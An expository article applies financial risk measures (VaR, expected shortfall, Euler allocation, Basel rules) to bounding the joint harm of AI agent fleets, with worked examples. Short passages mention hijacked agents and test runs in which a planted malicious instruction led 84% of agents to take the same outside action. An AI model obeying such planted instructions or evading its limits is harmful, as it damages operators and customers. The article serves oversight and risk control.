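# Bounding the joint harm of many AI agents with risk measures from finance

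## How agents that each keep their limits can breach a common one

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal in a loop. The model plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a payment system or a code repository, observes the result, and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow.

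A fleet is a set of AI agents whose harms count against one common limit. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give as typical cases hundreds of coding assistants on one underlying model and a group of triage assistants on one clinical model. A company's board, an insurer or a regulator may set the common limit. Every agent could stay within its own limit while the fleet does more harm than the common limit allows. Banks pose a similar problem, since several that look sound individually can fail together, and finance has developed risk measures with this in mind. Whether those measures can bound a fleet's joint harm is much less settled.

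Agents in a fleet can jointly breach a common limit without exchanging messages. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that most ran several agents but rarely connected them by design, except in coding tools, where one agent often starts others and hands them parts of the job. Agents working for different employees interacted by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code. Joint harm is already a concern even where agents are not connected. Reid and colleagues also point out that a company can start many copies of an agent from one specification, and a flaw in the specification is then present in every copy.

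### Limits on a single agent

A per-agent limit restricts what one agent may do or risk, and an operator can check it without looking at the other agents. Companies already use several kinds. *x402 agent spending controls*, from the digital-asset payment infrastructure firm Fireblocks, describes a maximum per purchase, a budget, a list of approved vendors, and an approval step for large amounts. An agent also can't spend more than the balance in its vault. The agent's own code doesn't cap amounts, so the limits on them are set in a separate layer of policy rules.

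Rate limits bound speed and volume. *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026), from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes an AWS gateway through which agents reach their tools and models, and where a team can cap how much each user consumes. AWS's general guidance also recommends budgets per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, with automatic cutoffs outside the agent's control loop. Permission checks work at the same gateway. Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a policy layer that intercepts every call and checks it against written rules before it runs.

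These are sensible controls, and because they sit outside the agent, a confused or hijacked model cannot waive them. The AWS cap also covers the combined use of all the agents that act for one user. But it counts requests and tokens, which track the cost of running agents much better than the harm they do. One call that deletes a customer database uses far less of the cap than a thousand harmless look-ups. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares existing mechanisms by scope and finds that nearly all of them govern one call, one effect or one task. Of the mechanisms it compares, the pre-trade risk check used by traders comes closest to limiting total exposure, but it covers only financial positions.

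### Supervising the firm and supervising the system

Bank supervisors distinguish between the soundness of individual institutions and the soundness of the financial system. Crockett (2000) drew this distinction in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, a speech to banking supervisors he gave while heading the Bank for International Settlements. Microprudential supervision aims to make the failure of an individual institution unlikely, while macroprudential supervision aims to limit the cost to the economy when a large part of the system gets into trouble. Crockett compares the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor gives each security equal and separate attention, while a macroprudential supervisor looks at how the portfolio performs.

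A microprudential supervisor starts with individual banks and sets the same target probability of insolvency for each. A macroprudential supervisor first decides what likelihood and cost of a crisis would be tolerable, then derives each bank's standard from that. To do so, it must judge how far banks get into trouble at the same time, and it sets a stricter standard for a bank whose failure would do more damage.

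Crockett had two objections to the belief that a system is stable as long as every institution in it is sound. Stability doesn't require every institution to be sound, because the occasional failure of one bank does no great harm. Nor is the soundness of each institution enough, because conduct that is prudent for one bank can be ruinous when all of them adopt it. One bank is prudent to tighten its lending in a recession, but if every bank does so, the recession deepens and their existing loans go bad. Crockett also observed, in a point that applies directly to fleets of agents, that costly episodes of distress have historically arisen more often from the exposure of many institutions to a common risk factor than from one failure that spreads to the rest.

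Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, apply the distinction to AI. They treat a single agent as a case of what banks call model risk, the risk of relying on a model that turns out to be wrong, and a fleet of agents on a shared model as a case of systemic risk. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it supports the structure of the analogy but doesn't establish the size of the risk. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), who approach the subject from law in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, are warier of the analogy. They argue that existing macroprudential tools address human failure rather than failures that emerge between agents, and they note that a committee of the British parliament has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026.

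Reed and colleagues overstate the difference between humans and agents when they also claim that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional, whereas agents may converge without any collaboration. Crockett's bankers tighten lending at the same time without conspiring, because each responds sensibly to the same recession. The degree of likeness among agents does seem new, since two copies of an agent may differ only in their current task, while two loan officers have different training and temperaments.

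### Measuring the joint harm

To say anything exact about a fleet one needs a quantity to bound. Let $L_i$ be the harm that agent $i$ causes over a stated period, say a day, in some unit such as dollars. The joint harm $L$ is the total harm of the fleet over the same period. When harms add,

$$L = L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_n .$$

Nobody knows $L$ in advance, so a limit has to apply to a feature of its probability distribution. The mean is a poor choice, because it can be the same for a fleet that does a little harm every day and one that does enormous harm once a decade. Financial risk managers therefore look at the tail, the rare and bad end of the distribution.

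Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest loss level that the outcome stays within with a stated probability $\alpha$, such as 99%:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \min\{\ell : P(L \le \ell) \ge \alpha\}.$$

It marks where the tail begins and carries no information about how bad things get beyond that point. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases, such as the worst 1%. One way to write it is as the average of VaR over all the stricter confidence levels:

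$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du .$$

The exact form matters when losses come in lumps, as they do when one counts failed agents. It is tempting to take all outcomes at or above the VaR and average them, but those outcomes may make up more than 1% of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a definition that takes only as much of the borderline outcome as is necessary to fill the 1%. They work with profits; for losses, and with $v$ for the VaR, it reads

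$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Big(E\big[L\,\mathbf 1_{\{L>v\}}\big] + v\,\big(P(L\le v)-\alpha\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathbf 1_{\{L>v\}}$ equals 1 when the loss exceeds $v$ and 0 otherwise.

What should one demand of such a measure? Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called a measure that has all of them coherent. For a risk measure $\rho$ and losses $L$ and $M$ they are:

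- Monotone: if $L \le M$ in every case, then $\rho(L) \le \rho(M)$. A loss that is never larger is never riskier.
- Translation-equivariant: $\rho(L + c) = \rho(L) + c$. A certain extra loss of $c$ raises the risk by exactly $c$.
- Positively homogeneous: $\rho(hL) = h\,\rho(L)$ for any $h > 0$. Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Subadditive: $\rho(L + M) \le \rho(L) + \rho(M)$. Putting two risks together never produces more risk than the two had apart.

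ES has all four properties, as Acerbi and Tasche proved for any distribution whose losses have a finite mean. VaR has all but subadditivity. *Some Properties of Euler Capital Allocation* (Holden, 2024) gives an example with two independent assets. One loses 200 with probability 0.75%, and the other loses 100 with probability 0.75%. Each asset avoids loss with probability 99.25%, so its VaR at the 99% level is 0. But the probability that neither loses is only $0.9925^2 \approx 98.5\%$, which is below 99%, and the VaR of the pair is 100.

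Holden regards this defect as mainly academic for banks, since most practitioners report that pooling reduces their measured risk by about 30%. Regulators took it more seriously, and Rau-Bredow records that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with ES in its 2016 rules for market risk. The defect has practical consequences for agents whose failures are rare and all-or-nothing.

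### The hundred-agent example

Suppose each of 100 agents causes a loss of 1 with probability 1% and no loss otherwise. On its own, each agent has a mean loss of 0.01. Its 99% VaR is 0, because it causes no loss in exactly 99% of cases, and its 99% ES is 1, because it causes a loss of 1 in all of the worst 1% of cases.

Suppose first that the agents fail independently. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution,

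$$P(L = k) = \binom{100}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{100-k},$$

and its mean is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. The probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 failures are about 36.6%, 37.0%, 18.5%, 6.1% and 1.5%. Up to three failures cover 98.16% of cases, which is not enough, and up to four cover 99.66%. The 99% VaR is therefore 4.

For the ES one has to fill up the worst 1%. Five or more failures occur in 0.343% of cases, and these contribute $\sum_{k\ge5} k\,P(L=k) \approx 0.01778$. The remaining 0.657% consists of cases with exactly four failures. So

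$$\mathrm{ES}_{99\%}(L) \approx \frac{0.01778 + 4 \times 0.00657}{0.01} \approx 4.4 .$$

(The tempting shortcut of averaging every case with four or more failures gives 4.2, and averaging only those above four gives 5.2.)

Now suppose the agents fail only when there is a common shock, a single event that makes many agents do harm at once, such as a faulty model update or a misleading signal that every agent receives. Here the shock has probability 1% and makes all the agents fail, so the joint harm is 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The mean is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, as before. Since $P(L \le 0) = 99\%$, the 99% VaR is 0. All the agents fail in the worst 1% of cases, so the ES is $(0.01 \times 100)/0.01 = 100$.

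| | Mean | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 agents, independent | 1 | 4 | about 4.4 |
| 100 agents, one common shock | 1 | 0 | 100 |

All of an agent's own figures, including its VaR of 0, are the same in both fleets because the agent itself is the same. An inspector who tested each agent separately, however thoroughly, could not tell which fleet they came from, even though one fleet can do 100 units of harm in a day and the other would almost certainly do fewer than six.

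The fleet's VaR also moves in the wrong direction, falling from 4 to 0 when the failures become perfectly linked, so a manager who minimised it would choose the common shock. Raising the confidence level from 99% to 99.1% makes the linked fleet's VaR jump from 0 to 100, while its ES does not change. Acerbi and Tasche showed that ES always changes continuously with the confidence level, which gives some protection against an arbitrary choice of threshold.

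Real fleets presumably lie between the two extremes, and even a small chance of a common shock matters. Suppose a shock that takes down all 100 agents has a probability of 0.2%, and each agent otherwise fails independently with a probability of about 0.8%, so that it still fails 1% of the time overall. The mean remains 1 and the 99% VaR remains 4, as under independence, but the ES rises to about 23. Statisticians call the tendency of extreme harms to arrive together tail dependence. It would not show in the fleet's everyday record, because on 499 days out of 500 the agents fail independently and slightly less often than their overall rate of 1%.

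### Where limits on single agents fail

The example isolates one weakness of per-agent limits. There are at least five, and they can operate together.

- Per-agent limits bound single actions or single agents, and nobody adds up the total. If each of 100 agents may cause a loss of 1, the limits together permit a loss of 100, whether or not anyone has agreed to it.
- An operator who expects the total to stay small is usually assuming that failures are independent. In public test runs that Mohammadi analysed, one malicious instruction in a shared resource led on average 84% of the agents that met it to take the same outside action, although they had different tasks. Testers planted the instruction on purpose, so the figure measures how far a shared trigger carries and not how often one turns up.
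- The fleet grows while the limits stay as they were. A thousand independent agents of the kind above have a mean loss of 10 and a 99% VaR of 18, and in a simulation of purchasing agents by Mohammadi the fleet kept within its common limit at ten agents and reached 48 times that limit at a thousand.
- Harms do not always add. If one agent deletes a file and another deletes its only backup, each has done something minor on its own terms, and the data are gone.
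- Agents react to one another. Nagaraj and Lee show that when each agent's conduct depends on what the rest of the fleet does, the joint harm is no longer a sum of separate contributions, and that common risk can then appear even among agents that run on different models.

The last two reflect a general point that *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes in its definitions: a system does not always behave well when its components do, so one has to assess the effects at the level of the whole system.

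### Five views and three questions

People who accept this still disagree about the remedy. One proposal is to keep limits on the individual agents but state them in a subadditive measure such as ES, so that the sum of the limits caps the fleet's measured risk. Another is to set a shared budget $B$, the largest measured risk that the whole fleet may carry, and divide it among the agents according to what each contributes to the tail. A third is to measure the risk of the whole system, including how harms combine and spread, instead of starting with the agents. Some computer scientists would rather have the software keep one running total, add to it before each action, and block any action that would push it over the limit. The most radical position is that no accounting removes the risk of a common shock, so the fleet's operator has to remove the shared cause, such as every agent's dependence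 on one model.

These views differ on three questions. Can anyone estimate the joint tail from the failures observed so far, when the most important failures are the rarest? If not, what can still be guaranteed when the dependence between agents is unknown? And do agents and limits affect each other, so that a limit that fitted the fleet when it was set no longer fits a month later?

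## The view that subadditive limits on each agent already bound the total

A defender of per-agent limits can reply that the limits in the hundred-agent example failed because they applied to the wrong quantity. Limits on each agent's ES do bound the fleet's ES, no matter how the agents' failures depend on one another.

The proof takes one line. Let agent $i$ have an ES of at most $b_i$, let the $b_i$ sum to at most $B$, and let harms add. Then

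$$\mathrm{ES}(L) = \mathrm{ES}(L_1 + \dots + L_n) \le \sum_i \mathrm{ES}(L_i) \le \sum_i b_i \le B .$$

The first inequality follows from subadditivity, the second holds because every agent keeps its limit, and the third holds because the operator chose limits that add up to no more than the total allowed. None of the three requires an assumption about how the agents' harms are correlated.

The fleet's 99% ES is its average harm over its worst 1% of cases, which is the sum of each agent's average harm over those cases. An agent's average over those cases can't be more than its average over the 1% of cases that are worst for that agent, which is its own 99% ES. So the fleet's ES can't be more than the sum of the agents' ES values.

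The two are equal for every agent when all the harms rise and fall together, because the fleet's worst cases are then also each agent's worst cases. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, calls losses co-monotonic when each is a non-decreasing function of one underlying variable, and notes that the ES of such losses adds up, so no other dependence between the same losses gives a higher total ES. Tasche also divides a portfolio's risk by the sum of the separate risks and calls the result the diversification index. For the hundred agents, the index is about 0.04 under independence, about 0.23 in the mixed case with a 0.2% chance of a shock, and 1 when a common shock causes every failure.

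Nagaraj and Lee treat a fleet on one base model as co-monotonic, and consider it a merit of coherent measures that they give such a fleet no diversification credit. Co-monotonicity seems too strong an assumption for real fleets, since agents on one model share its faults but not their tasks or permissions. In Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation, the hidden variables that trigger attacks have a correlation of 0.55, not 1. But the argument for per-agent limits is appealing largely because it doesn't depend on how correlated the agents are.

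The view is strongest when an agent's loss has a hard ceiling. An agent that can't spend more than the $500 in its vault has an ES of at most $500, whatever the probabilities of its losses. Forty such agents can't lose more than $20,000 in total. ES adds little here, because the sum of the ceilings already bounds the loss in every case. ES matters for agents whose worst possible loss is too large to cover fully with reserves, such as a coding agent that could in principle delete a production database.

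### Why the limits cannot use VaR

Suppose each of the hundred agents stays within a 99% VaR limit of 0. The limits sum to 0, but the independent fleet has a VaR of 4. The fleet with a common shock is more dangerous, yet its VaR is 0, so the limits appear to work for it.

Artzner and colleagues gave nearly the same argument as the one above as one of their reasons for making subadditivity an axiom. A manager with a fixed amount of cash to cover two trading desks can give each desk its own limit and, if the measure is subadditive, know that the cash covers both desks together. Artzner and colleagues summarized the axiom as "a merger does not create extra risk" and pointed out that without it a firm might break itself up just to lower its capital requirement.

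An operator of agents could do the same much more cheaply. Suppose one agent does three jobs, each with an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong and causing a loss of 1. Something goes wrong in about 2.4% of cases, so the agent's 99% VaR is 1. If three agents do one job each, each has a VaR of 0, although the work is the same. Splitting the jobs raises total ES, however, from about 1.02 for the single agent to 2.4 for the three agents, or 0.8 each.

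Some economists reject the axiom because a company can reduce its risk by moving a dangerous business into a subsidiary, so that the parent survives if the subsidiary collapses. This objection is fair when measuring shareholders' losses, but it has less force here because $L$ counts harm to anyone, and placing an agent in a separate company does not reduce the harm to customers whose data have leaked.

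### What bank regulators did with the idea

According to the *Revised market risk framework* from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, weaknesses in the old rules had left banks' trading books with far too little capital before the 2008 crisis. The committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) proposed replacing VaR with ES, mainly because VaR can't capture the size of losses in the tail and had given banks an incentive to take on tail risk. The committee also lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5%, expecting broadly similar coverage and more stable results. For a normal distribution, the two measures are nearly equal, with the 99% VaR at 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5% ES at 2.34, but for the hundred agents with a common shock, the VaR is 0 and the ES is 40.

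The committee did not trust banks to estimate their own diversification credit. Estimated correlations had proved very unstable, especially under stress, and hedges could stop working when banks needed them. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from 2023, a bank therefore computes its ES twice for the risks it can model. One figure, $\mathrm{ES}_{\text{whole}}$, uses the bank's own correlations throughout. The other adds up separate ES figures for five broad classes of risk, such as interest rates and equities, with no credit for diversification between the classes. The requirement is the average:

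$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ES}_{\text{whole}} + \tfrac12 \sum_{k=1}^{5}\mathrm{ES}_k .$$

So the rule gives half its weight to the sum of separate ES figures, which is all the per-agent view uses. Applied by analogy to the hundred independent agents, the formula would require a reserve of about 52. This compromise gives up the guarantee, because an operator who wrongly believed the agents were independent would hold 52 against a possible loss of 100.

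Despite the move to ES, the *Internal models approach* keeps VaR, at 99.9% over one year, for the risk that a borrower defaults. This matters for agents because defaults, which are rare and all-or-nothing, resemble agent failures more closely than daily price movements do.

### Conditions on the limits

The one-line proof is correct, so the conclusion can be false only if a premise is false. Most of the premises are easy to violate by accident.

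The limits have to sum to $B$. In a large company, each department would probably set limits for its own agents, so someone with authority over all the departments has to be responsible for the total.

The bound also requires that the number of agents stay fixed or that new agents draw on limits already counted in the total. Agents can start other agents, and Reid and colleagues note that an agent that receives a request tends to treat it as already approved. If the hundred agents have a limit of 1 each, fifty more with the same limit raise the bound from 100 to 150 without any agent breaking a rule. If the harm of every sub-agent counts as harm by its parent, the parent can divide its own limit among its sub-agents. By subadditivity, their combined risk stays within that limit, so the total bound doesn't change.

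The limits must all cover the same period. An agent that causes a loss of 1 with probability 0.01% on any day has a daily 99% ES of 0.01, but its ES over a hundred days is 1. Adding a daily limit for one agent to a quarterly limit for another therefore does not give a useful bound on the total.

Differences in confidence level are easier to overlook. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 99% ES of 1 but a 95% ES of only 0.2, because the 95% average includes four harmless cases for every harmful one. Suppose 50 of the hundred agents have limits of 1 at the 99% level and the other 50 have limits of 0.2 at the 95% level. The limits sum to 60, but if a common shock makes all the agents fail together, the fleet's 99% ES is 100. When losses are never negative, five times the 95% ES is an upper bound on the 99% ES, and converting the 0.2 limits this way raises the sum to 100. The Basel Committee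 avoids the problem by prescribing one confidence level, a common base period of ten days, and the same period of stress for the separate and combined calculations.

The bound requires each agent's ES to include common shocks, and this is the condition most likely to fail in practice. Suppose testers run each agent in a closed environment that never receives the faulty update or misleading signal that causes all the failures. They would record an ES of 0 for every agent, but the fleet's ES would still be 100. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, attackers trigger only 3% of episodes, but those episodes make up 98% of the worst 1%. An attack simultaneously makes an agent more likely to do harm, makes the harm harder to reverse and widens the agent's reach. This mechanism is plausible whatever the exact figures, and a tester who sampled only ordinary episodes would miss nearly the whole tail.

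Banks have to calculate ES as if their current portfolio were going through the worst twelve months for that portfolio in a record that goes back at least to 2007. No fleet of agents has a comparable record, yet an operator who relies on per-agent limits still has to know how often common shocks hit each agent and how hard. The operator doesn't need to know which agents a shock hits together.

### When harms do more than add

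The proof also needs $L$ to be no larger than the sum of the $L_i$. This holds when harms overlap. For example, if two agents delete the same file, the joint harm is less than the sum, and the bound still holds because ES is monotone. But if agents produce some harms only in combination, $L$ can exceed the sum, and the proof no longer applies.

Suppose a hundred agents use a database that can serve ten requests at once, and every request beyond the tenth causes a loss of 1. If $N$ is the number of agents that send a request in a given minute, the joint harm is

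$$L = \max(N - 10,\ 0).$$

An agent on its own never causes a loss, so its ES is 0 at every confidence level. Suppose each of the hundred agents sends a request in 5% of minutes. If they act independently, $N$ averages 5 but exceeds 10 in about 1.1% of minutes, and the fleet's 99% ES is about 1.6. If a shared signal prompts them all in the same 5% of minutes, $L$ is 90 in each of those minutes and the fleet's 99% ES is 90. The per-agent limits sum to 0 in both cases.

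Subadditivity still holds here, but it applies to the sum of the agents' separate harms, and $L$ isn't that sum. One could make the individual harms add up to the total again by splitting the loss afterwards among the agents that acted. With the shared signal, each would bear 0.9, and the shares would sum to 90. But an agent's share would then depend on how many others acted in the same minute, so nobody could check it by looking at that agent alone, and a limit on it would no longer be a per-agent limit. Measures of the whole system instead start by describing directly how individual actions combine into joint harm.

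Thresholds are only one way harmless agents can combine badly. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, model an agent as a language model that repeatedly asks a computer to run programs, and call it unsafe if it ever requests a program from a dangerous class. They show that agents which are provably safe alone can still behave unsafely as a group, but they don't estimate how often this happens. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a single agent will request a dangerous program. Bounding memory and running time makes the question decidable but still intractable. An operator therefore can't generally certify an agent's ES by analysing it, and has to rely on the agent's record or on a hard ceiling such as the vault balance.

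Adding harms up also requires a common unit. Nagaraj and Lee doubt that there is a defensible exchange rate between a dollar, an exposed customer record and a breach of compliance rules. They set a separate ES limit for each kind of harm and cap the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. The subadditivity argument works within each kind of harm, so adapting the view to separate limits requires little more than extra bookkeeping.

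Their treatment of scale is harder to reconcile with it. They drop positive homogeneity and keep the weaker property of convexity, arguing that risk grows faster than the size of a deployment once human reviewers can't keep up. But a measure that gives two identical, perfectly linked agents more than twice the risk of one violates subadditivity, so the sum of the limits no longer bounds the total. It seems better to leave ES as it is and include the overloaded reviewers in $L$, as with the overloaded database. Either way, per-agent limits don't cover harm that arises because the fleet is large.

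### The price of ignoring dependence

Where all the conditions hold, per-agent limits do bound the total, but they can reserve far more than the fleet needs. They reserve 100 for the hundred agents, while the fleet needs only about 4.4 if the agents are independent. The gap widens as the fleet grows. A thousand independent agents of the same kind have a 99% ES of about 19, so a budget of 20 could cover all of them if the operator knew they were independent, but per-agent limits would allow only 20 agents.

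Whether this is wasteful depends on how much the operator knows. Even the 0.2% chance of a common shock in the mixed case would be hard to rule out from a year of quiet operation, and an operator who reserves 100 doesn't have to rule it out. But such a large reserve also puts pressure on the operator to find some credit for diversification, and then to divide the smaller budget among the agents by what each adds to the fleet's tail risk, its Euler contribution.

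### Checking an ES forecast against events

A limit stated in ES is useful only if someone can tell whether the ES figures are right. Risk managers do this by backtesting, which means comparing past forecasts with the losses that followed. A well-known objection is that ES is unsuited to backtesting because it is not elicitable.

A statistic is elicitable if some scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true value. The mean is elicitable because it minimises the expected squared error. VaR is elicitable too, at least when only one loss level fits its definition. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) recounts the statistician Tilmann Gneiting's proof that ES is not elicitable. If two distributions share a value of an elicitable statistic, any mixture of them also has that value.

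A small example shows how ES violates this. Agent A loses exactly 1 every day, so its 99% ES is 1. Agent B loses 2 with probability 0.5% and otherwise nothing, so its 99% ES is also 1. Each morning the operator tosses a coin to decide which of them to run. The loss is then 2 with probability 0.25% and 1 with probability 50%, and the ES is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.0025 + 1 \times 0.0075}{0.01} = 1.25 .$$

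Suppose a suitable scoring rule existed. A report of 1 would then get the best expected score for both A and B. The expected score under the coin toss is the average of the two, so a report of 1 would be best there as well. But the true value for the coin toss is 1.25, so no such rule can exist.

The reply is that ES becomes elicitable in company. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of scoring rules for a forecaster who reports both numbers. Rewritten for losses, with $v$ for the reported VaR, $e$ for the reported ES, $\ell$ for the actual loss and $(\ell - v)^+$ for the excess of $\ell$ over $v$ (or 0 if there is none), one of them is

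$$S(v,e,\ell) = (\ell - v)^+ - (1-\alpha)(\ell - v) + \exp(-e)\left[\,v - e - 1 + \frac{(\ell - v)^+}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

Lower scores are better. The terms before the exponential depend only on $v$. When $v$ is the true VaR, the expected value of the remaining terms is lowest when $e$ equals the ES, which is $v$ plus $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the average excess over $v$, counting outcomes below $v$ as zero excess. Once the VaR fixes where the tail begins, estimating the ES amounts to estimating a mean.

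Fissler and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of backtesting: testing whether a bank's forecasts are consistent with its losses, and ranking two forecasting methods. Only the ranking requires elicitability, and the joint score is enough for it. They argue that regulators should care about the ranking. In simulations with 250 observations each, conventional tests accepted a crude model even though a better-informed one was available. They suggest that a regulator could go further and require a bank to show that its model beats a standard one, much as a drug company has to show that a new medicine works. The same rule would be appropriate for an operator who uses its own ES estimates to justify a larger fleet.

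ES can also be tested without a joint score. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) proposes testing VaR forecasts at several confidence levels together, which implicitly tests ES because ES is an average of such VaRs.

The elicitability objection is therefore weak, and the shortage of data is a much more serious problem. In 250 days, one expects only two or three days in the worst 1%. For default risk, the Basel Committee concedes that standard backtesting can't directly validate a model at the 99.9% level over a year, and it tells banks to rely more on stress tests and scenario analysis. Per-agent limits ease the shortage for failures that strike agents separately, since a hundred similar agents produce 25,000 agent-days of experience in those 250 days. But a common shock that hits all hundred at once has still had only 250 days in which to appear.

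## The view that one budget should be divided by contribution to the tail

An operator who wants credit for failures that happen at different times has to measure the risk of the whole fleet first, compare it with the shared budget $B$, and then work out how much of the total each agent accounts for. An agent that fails on the fleet's worst days uses much more of the budget than one that tends to fail when everything else is fine.

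The easiest way to divide the total is in proportion to each agent's separate risk. Baione, De Angelis and Granito (2018) call this the haircut principle in *On a capital allocation principle coherent with the solvency 2 standard formula*. They write that European insurance rules give insurers credit for diversification but, as far as they know, prescribe no method for dividing it among lines of business. The haircut principle ignores correlation, so it is a poor guide for fleets of agents. If a hundred agents each have an ES of 1, each gets the same share, even if sixty of them always fail together and the other forty never fail at the same time as any other agent.

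### Euler's theorem

Each agent has a size $u_i$. A size of 1 means the agent as currently deployed, and 1.1 means every loss it causes is 10% larger, perhaps because the operator raised its spending cap by 10%. The joint harm is then $L(u) = \sum_i u_i L_i$, and the fleet's risk is a function of the sizes, $f(u) = \rho(L(u))$.

If $\rho$ is positively homogeneous, multiplying every size by $t$ multiplies the risk by $t$, so $f(tu) = t f(u)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and then setting $t = 1$ gives Euler's theorem:

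$$f(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}(u).$$

Each term is one agent's Euler contribution, which is the agent's size times the rate at which the fleet's risk grows with that size. The contributions add up exactly to the fleet's risk. Holden credits Litterman, who wrote about portfolio risk in the 1990s, with first proposing that firms allocate capital this way.

### Contributions to ES and to VaR

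For ES the derivative has a simple form. The fleet's 99% ES is the highest average loss over any set of cases with a total probability of 1%. If agent $i$ grows slightly, the loss in the existing worst cases rises by whatever agent $i$ loses in them. The set of worst cases may also change, but the cases that enter or leave it lie on its border and have almost the same total loss, so the swap has no first-order effect. What remains is the agent's average loss over the fleet's worst cases:

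$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L_i \mid L) = E\big[L_i \mid L \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)\big].$$

If $L$ has a lump of probability at the VaR, only part of the borderline outcome counts, as in the definition of ES itself. (For a bank within a banking system, economists call a close relative of this quantity the marginal expected shortfall.)

For VaR, the corresponding formula is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L_i \mid L) = E\big[L_i \mid L = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)\big],$$

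which averages only over cases where the fleet loses exactly the VaR. Targino, Peters and Shevchenko (2015), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models*, point out that for continuous losses this event has probability zero, whereas the event in the ES formula has probability $1-\alpha$. In 10,000 simulated days, an ES contribution at the 99% level is an average over 100 days, while a VaR contribution rests on a single day.

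The usual remedy is to include days whose loss is close to the VaR. Tasche does this with a kernel, which gives a day more weight the closer its loss is to the VaR. The contributions then no longer add up exactly to the VaR, though the gap tends to be small in practice. Someone also has to choose how close a loss must be to count. ES contributions aren't easy to estimate either. Tasche cites a comparison by Yamai and Yoshiba that found estimates of both VaR and ES contributions very volatile, which is why simulations often oversample the bad cases.

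### The mixed-fleet example

Suppose sixty agents share a model that fails with probability 1%, and each loses 1 when the model fails. Forty other agents each lose 1 with probability 1%, independently of one another and of the shared model. Every agent has a 99% ES of 1, so testing the agents separately would not distinguish the two groups.

The fleet loses at least 60 when the shared model fails and at most 40 when it doesn't, so the worst 1% of cases are exactly those in which the shared model fails. In those cases the sixty sharing agents lose 60 in total, and the forty independent agents lose $40 \times 0.01 = 0.4$ on average, as they do in all other cases. The fleet's ES is therefore 60.4, to which each sharing agent contributes 1 and each independent agent contributes 0.01. The haircut would have assigned 0.604 to each agent.

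VaR works much worse for the same fleet. Cases without a shared failure make up exactly 99% of the total, so the 99% VaR has to cover all of them, including the one in which all forty independent agents fail at once. The VaR is therefore 40, and that one case, with a probability of about $10^{-80}$, determines the contributions: 1 for each independent agent and 0 for each sharing agent. At the 99.1% level the VaR is 60, and the contributions are 0 for each independent agent and 1 for each sharing agent. At 98.9% the VaR is 3, and the sharing agents again contribute nothing. Holden found the same defect in the two-asset example with possible losses of 200 and 100, where the asset that can lose 100 receives the whole VaR and the other receives none.

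Now suppose the operator moves thirty of the sixty agents to a second model, which also fails with probability 1% but independently of the first. Both models fail together in 0.01% of cases, and exactly one fails in 1.98%. The worst 1% of cases consists of all the double failures and half of the single ones, starting with those in which the most independent agents also fail. An independent agent fails in about 33% of the single-failure cases, so all of those fit into the half. The ES is

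$$\frac{0.0001 \times 60.4 + 0.0099 \times 30 + 0.0198 \times 0.4}{0.01} \approx 31.1 .$$

| | Fleet's 99% ES | Each sharing agent | Each independent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty agents on one model | 60.4 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Thirty agents on each of two models | about 31.1 | about 0.51 | about 0.02 |

An operator with a budget of 40 would have to shrink the original fleet but could run the second one as it is. Per-agent ES limits would not reflect the improvement, because each agent's own ES is still 1.

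The size of this credit depends heavily on the confidence level. At the 99.99% level, the worst cases are those in which both models fail, so the two-model fleet's ES is 60.4, hardly better than the one-model fleet's 62.8. A board that mainly fears the worst day in thirty years would gain little from the second model, even if the two models' faults are independent. Adding the second model also leaves the mean loss at 1 and nearly doubles the chance that at least one model fails, from 1% to 1.99%.

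### What the split is good for

Banks divide risk mainly to decide which businesses to expand. They compare businesses by their return on risk-adjusted capital (RORAC), the expected profit divided by the capital held against losses. For a fleet, let $m_i$ be the expected value of agent $i$'s work, $M$ the fleet's total, $\rho$ the fleet's risk and $\rho_i$ the agent's contribution. If the agent grows by a small fraction $h$, the fleet's ratio becomes approximately

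$$\frac{M + h\,m_i}{\rho + h\,\rho_i},$$

which is higher than $M/\rho$ exactly when $m_i/\rho_i$ is higher than $M/\rho$. An operator can therefore compare each agent's ratio with the fleet's and expand the agents that come out ahead.

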